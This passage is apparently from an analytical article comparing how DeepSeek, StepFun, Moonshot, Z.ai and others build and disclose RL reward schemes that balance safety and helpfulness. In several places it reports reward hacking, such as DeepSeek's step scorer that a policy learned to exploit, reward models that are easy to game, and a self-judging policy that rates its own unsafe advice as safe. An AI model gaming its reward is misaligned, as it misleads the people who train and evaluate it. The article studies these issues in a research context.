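Developers may use methods that their reports don't mention. Moonshot gives examples of the values that its judges apply, including helpfulness, relevance and the right level of detail. Safety isn't among the examples, but the list may be incomplete. DeepSeek adapted V4's training from that of an earlier model, V3.2, so V4 may have kept parts of the earlier training that DeepSeek doesn't mention. Developers can also handle safety outside the reward, as Meta did with Llama 3's training examples.

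In 2024, two other developers disclosed that they used preference strength. Apple used it in the reward-model loss for its foundation models, through the soft labels described by Gunter and colleagues. Nvidia used the reward gaps from a separate model to train Nemotron-4 340B with Reward-aware Preference Optimization.

### DeepSeek-V4 judges its own answers

For tasks that a program can't check, DeepSeek stopped using reward models that return a single number. Instead, the policy itself judges answers against a rubric, and reinforcement learning trains it both to answer and to judge. DeepSeek says this makes the scores highly robust and requires only a small, varied set of human annotations, but it reports no comparison with a separate reward model to support these claims.

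Because the policy also judges responses, one error could affect both what it writes and how it judges. If it has wrongly learned that two household chemicals are safe to mix, it may recommend mixing them and then rate that recommendation as safe. A separate reward model can share the error, especially if it started from the same model as the policy, but the developer can retrain or replace it without changing the policy. How well the rubrics and human annotations prevent such errors depends on what they cover.

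DeepSeek also changed how it combines abilities. It trained specialist models for different domains, then merged more than ten of them by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate others. This replaced the stage in which V3.2 had learned from several kinds of task at once. The distillation loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_i)$$

where $\pi_i$ is a specialist and $w_i$ its weight. If every specialist counts on every prompt and the weights add up to 1, the loss is lowest when

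$$\pi(y|x) \propto \prod_i \pi_i(y|x)^{w_i}$$

The weights can therefore work like coefficients in a sum of rewards, much as in PRISM. If each specialist started from the same reference model and reached the best policy for its own reward, the merged policy would be the best one for the weighted sum of those rewards.

For example, a safety specialist might refuse a prompt 90% of the time and a helpfulness specialist 20% of the time. With equal weights, the merged model's odds of refusing would be $\sqrt{9\times0.25}=1.5$, so it would refuse 60% of the time.

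DeepSeek describes something closer to assigning each prompt to one scorer, as it did for R1. It says the merged model learns from whichever specialist is relevant, such as the mathematics specialist for a mathematics problem. But it gives no values for the weights, and none of its examples includes a safety specialist, so outsiders can't tell how the final model balances safety and helpfulness when a prompt involves both.

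### Step 3.5 Flash still learns from pairs

StepFun also uses a generative reward model for open-ended tasks, but trains it on preference pairs with a log-sigmoid loss like that of an ordinary reward model. The generative reward model compares each answer with a fixed reference answer and gives a confidence score. StepFun converts this score into a Bradley-Terry win rate, the probability that the answer would beat the reference, and uses that as the reward.

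This resembles Wang, Nagpal and colleagues' transformed reward, which also measures each answer against a reference. They took the logarithm of the probability, though, which changes how much the reward depends on poor answers. If StepFun's confidence score is on the log-odds scale, one extra point adds the following:

| Score before the extra point | Added to the win rate | Added to its logarithm |
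|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Both rewards flatten for answers much better than the reference. The win rate also flattens for much worse answers, so it gives little reward for improving a terrible answer to a bad one. A developer who wanted severe safety failures to matter most would have reason to prefer the logarithm.

StepFun gives a reward of zero to any answer with a fabricated citation, an overconfident claim or inconsistent language. Zero is the lowest possible reward because a win rate can't be negative, so no improvement elsewhere can make up for one of these faults. A safety rule could work the same way, but StepFun doesn't mention one in its description of the reward.

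The judge can also reach the right preference for the wrong reason. StepFun therefore added a second model, MetaRM, that lowers the judge's training reward when its reasoning is faulty. In a test over 200 reinforcement learning steps on an internal model, adding MetaRM improved scores on every benchmark by 0.5% to 3%. The test supports checking a judge's reasoning, but it doesn't compare a generative judge with an ordinary reward model.

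When StepFun trained the model to write research reports, a judge marked each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or unsatisfied. The middle mark often didn't match expert preferences, so StepFun converted the three marks into two reward levels. It says that training then converged faster towards the behaviour experts wanted. This resembles Meta's removal of weak preferences for Llama 3, although StepFun's marks describe single answers rather than the gap between two.

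### GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 explain their choice of scorers

Z.ai divides the goals of GLM-5's general training into correctness, emotional intelligence and quality on specific tasks. Correctness includes following instructions and avoiding factual errors, and Z.ai calls it a prerequisite for the other two. A gate on correctness could enforce that order, but a weighted sum would allow a warm, well-written answer to make up for a factual error. Z.ai doesn't give the formula, so readers can't tell which tradeoffs the reward permits.

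It does give reasons for using three kinds of scorer:

| Scorer | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Precise and easy to interpret | Cover only what a rule can express |
| Outcome reward models, which score finished answers | Consistent scores, efficient training | Easier for the policy to exploit |
| Generative reward models | Harder to exploit | Scores vary more |

The weakness of generative judges matters for methods such as GRPO, which can amplify noise in the scores. Averaging four independent judgements would halve the standard deviation of that noise, but judging would take four times as much computation. Averaging wouldn't remove an error that the judge makes every time.

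Moonshot scores tasks with checkable results using rules, and general tasks using generative reward models. It gives these models several alternative rubrics, chosen for the type of task, so that the policy can't adapt to a single set of preferences. Moonshot doesn't say how it weights the rubrics or the qualities within them.

It is much more specific about the tradeoff between correctness and length. Its method, Toggle, alternates between two phases. One uses the ordinary reward $r$, and the other uses

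$$\tilde r(x,y) = \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } \bar r(x) < \lambda \text{ or } |y| \le \text{budget}(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward of the answers to that prompt, $|y|$ is the length of the answer, and $\lambda$ is a threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the policy writes eight answers. If six are correct, the average is 0.75, which is above the threshold, so a correct answer over the length budget gets no reward. If three are correct, the average is 0.375, which is below it, so a long correct answer gets its full reward. The policy therefore has to become accurate on a problem before length counts. Nvidia similarly made its length reward depend on correctness. Moonshot tested Toggle on the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking model and reports 25% to 30% fewer output tokens with a negligible effect on performance.

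A developer could use the same form for safety and helpfulness, for instance by withholding the helpfulness reward from unsafe answers, but Moonshot's formula doesn't show that Moonshot did so. A model report can give an exact rule for one tradeoff without giving one for another.

### Published coefficients can mislead

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) is one of the few recent reports that give numerical coefficients. Its model predicts what an agent's environment will return, so the reward measures accuracy rather than safety. A language model scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and the developers multiply the average by 5 to get a rubric reward between 5 and 25. For part of the data, a program also checks the prediction and returns either 0 or 25. The developers weight the rubric reward and the program's result 9 to 1.

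If the ratio is a pair of weights, each score's influence also depends on how much that score varies. Suppose the rubric rewards for a group of predictions have a standard deviation of 2, and half of the predictions pass the program's check, which gives the check's rewards a standard deviation of 12.5. After weighting, the standard deviations are 1.8 and 1.25, so the rubric has only about 1.4 times as much influence as the check, even though its weight is nine times as large.

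If a developer publishes only the weights for safety and helpfulness, readers can reproduce the formula but not the balance it creates. They also need the spread of the two scores, preferably among answers to the same prompt.

A safety score's meaning can also depend on undisclosed training data. When Alibaba's team changed the ratio of safe to unsafe examples used to train Qwen3Guard, some borderline cases switched labels. In the hybrid reward, a switched label could turn a positive reward into −10 with no change to the published formula.

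### Judges and rules have not fully replaced pairwise reward models

The table partly supports the idea that developers are replacing reward models trained on preference pairs. Seven of the eight accounts from 2023 to 2025 describe at least one trained reward model. All four from 2026 describe generative judges, and DeepSeek says it stopped using reward models that return a single number.

The reports give clearer evidence of a change in the scorer's form than in its training data. StepFun's judge writes out its reasoning, but StepFun still trains it on preference pairs. GLM-5's system still uses ordinary reward models alongside generative ones. In describing Kimi K2.5's reward, Moonshot doesn't say how it trained the judges, so that model isn't evidence for or against the use of pairs.

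Prompted judges also predate 2026. OpenAI used one in 2024 to check whether responses followed safety rules, and DeepSeek-V3 voted on answers to open-ended questions using written principles. As is conventional, DeepSeek also used preference data to train a reward model for V3. The training examples contained both a reward and the reasoning behind it, which DeepSeek hoped would make the scores harder to exploit.

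Developers who adopted judges early had reasons other than higher accuracy on preference pairs. DeepSeek emphasises the smaller need for human labels, Z.ai the resistance to exploitation, and Moonshot the ability to assess qualities that are hard to write as rules. On RewardBench, DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.0 as a judge, both overall and on safety. Taking a vote of six judgements raised those scores to 89.6 and 89.5. In Nvidia's comparison of losses from the same year, the better of the two reward models trained with the weighted loss scored 93.7 overall and 94.3 on safety. Nvidia selected its model using RewardBench, so the comparison somewhat favours it, and newer judges may be more accurate.

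Rules are mostly used for tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer or run the code. A program can't easily decide whether a reply to an ambiguous medical question is safe and useful. Even on checkable tasks, a model can do better than a simple program. StepFun found that a model-based checker did better than a standard rule-based one on science and mathematics problems, by 2.0% on average over 450 training steps.

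### Disclosure has become narrower in these examples

Among the main model reports in the table, four of the five from 2023 to 2025 make clear whether safety has its own reward score, but none of the four from 2026 does. If the four clear reports were spread at random among the nine, all four would fall in the earlier group only about 4% of the time.

That calculation overstates the evidence for a general decline, because the nine reports aren't a random sample. Several of the earlier ones are in the table because they explain how their rewards work, while many less informative reports from the same years are missing. The 2026 reports come from only four developers, all Chinese companies, so they can't show what American or European developers now disclose.

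Comparing models from the same developer avoids part of this problem. DeepSeek's description of V3's rewards includes no separate safety score. For R1, DeepSeek described two scorers, their training data and how it assigned prompts to them. Its description of V4 is again much less specific about safety. DeepSeek's disclosure therefore rose and then fell, rather than declining steadily.

The 2026 reports give more detail on other subjects, including formulas for keeping long training runs stable, controlling answer length and merging specialist models. These problems are important for agents that work through many steps, and developers may consider the solutions more useful to other researchers than another chat reward. Some may also avoid publishing safety rules that users could exploit. The reports don't establish either motive.

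Some of the fullest accounts appear outside the main model reports. OpenAI described rule-based rewards and safe-completions in separate papers, and the Qwen team separately published its hybrid reward with a safety classifier, so a count of main model reports would miss all three. These papers are useful for evaluating a method, but they don't necessarily describe everything that went into a commercial model.

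### A dropped component may still have worked

The table shows that developers use different methods, but not which methods work better, because each pair of models differs in much more than the reward. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, while DeepSeek-V3.2 has 671 billion. DeepSeek also changed the judge and replaced the mixed stage of reinforcement learning with distillation. If V4 is safer or more helpful, any of these changes could be responsible.

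Differences in evaluation can be as large as the effects a developer hopes to measure. Mu and colleagues used two classifiers to evaluate the same helpfulness-only policy on the WildChat prompts, and the results differed by 16 points. Two reports that used different classifiers could therefore differ by that much even if their models behaved identically.

Developers can also drop a component because it costs too much, duplicates another part of the system or no longer helps enough under their own conditions. Meta gave the last of these reasons for dropping the margin when it trained Llama 3.

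A model report is more informative when it explains why a method failed than when it simply leaves the method out. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reconstructs the development of DeepSeek-R1 from the first version of its report. In that version, DeepSeek explained why it had abandoned process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning instead of the final answer. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. It also found that a learned scorer led to reward hacking and needed repeated retraining.

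Other developers can use these reasons to judge whether they would face the same obstacles. Someone working on formal proofs, where software can check every step, would not face the first two. But DeepSeek says it made these attempts early in the project, so their failure does not rule out success with a later model or a better step-by-step scorer.
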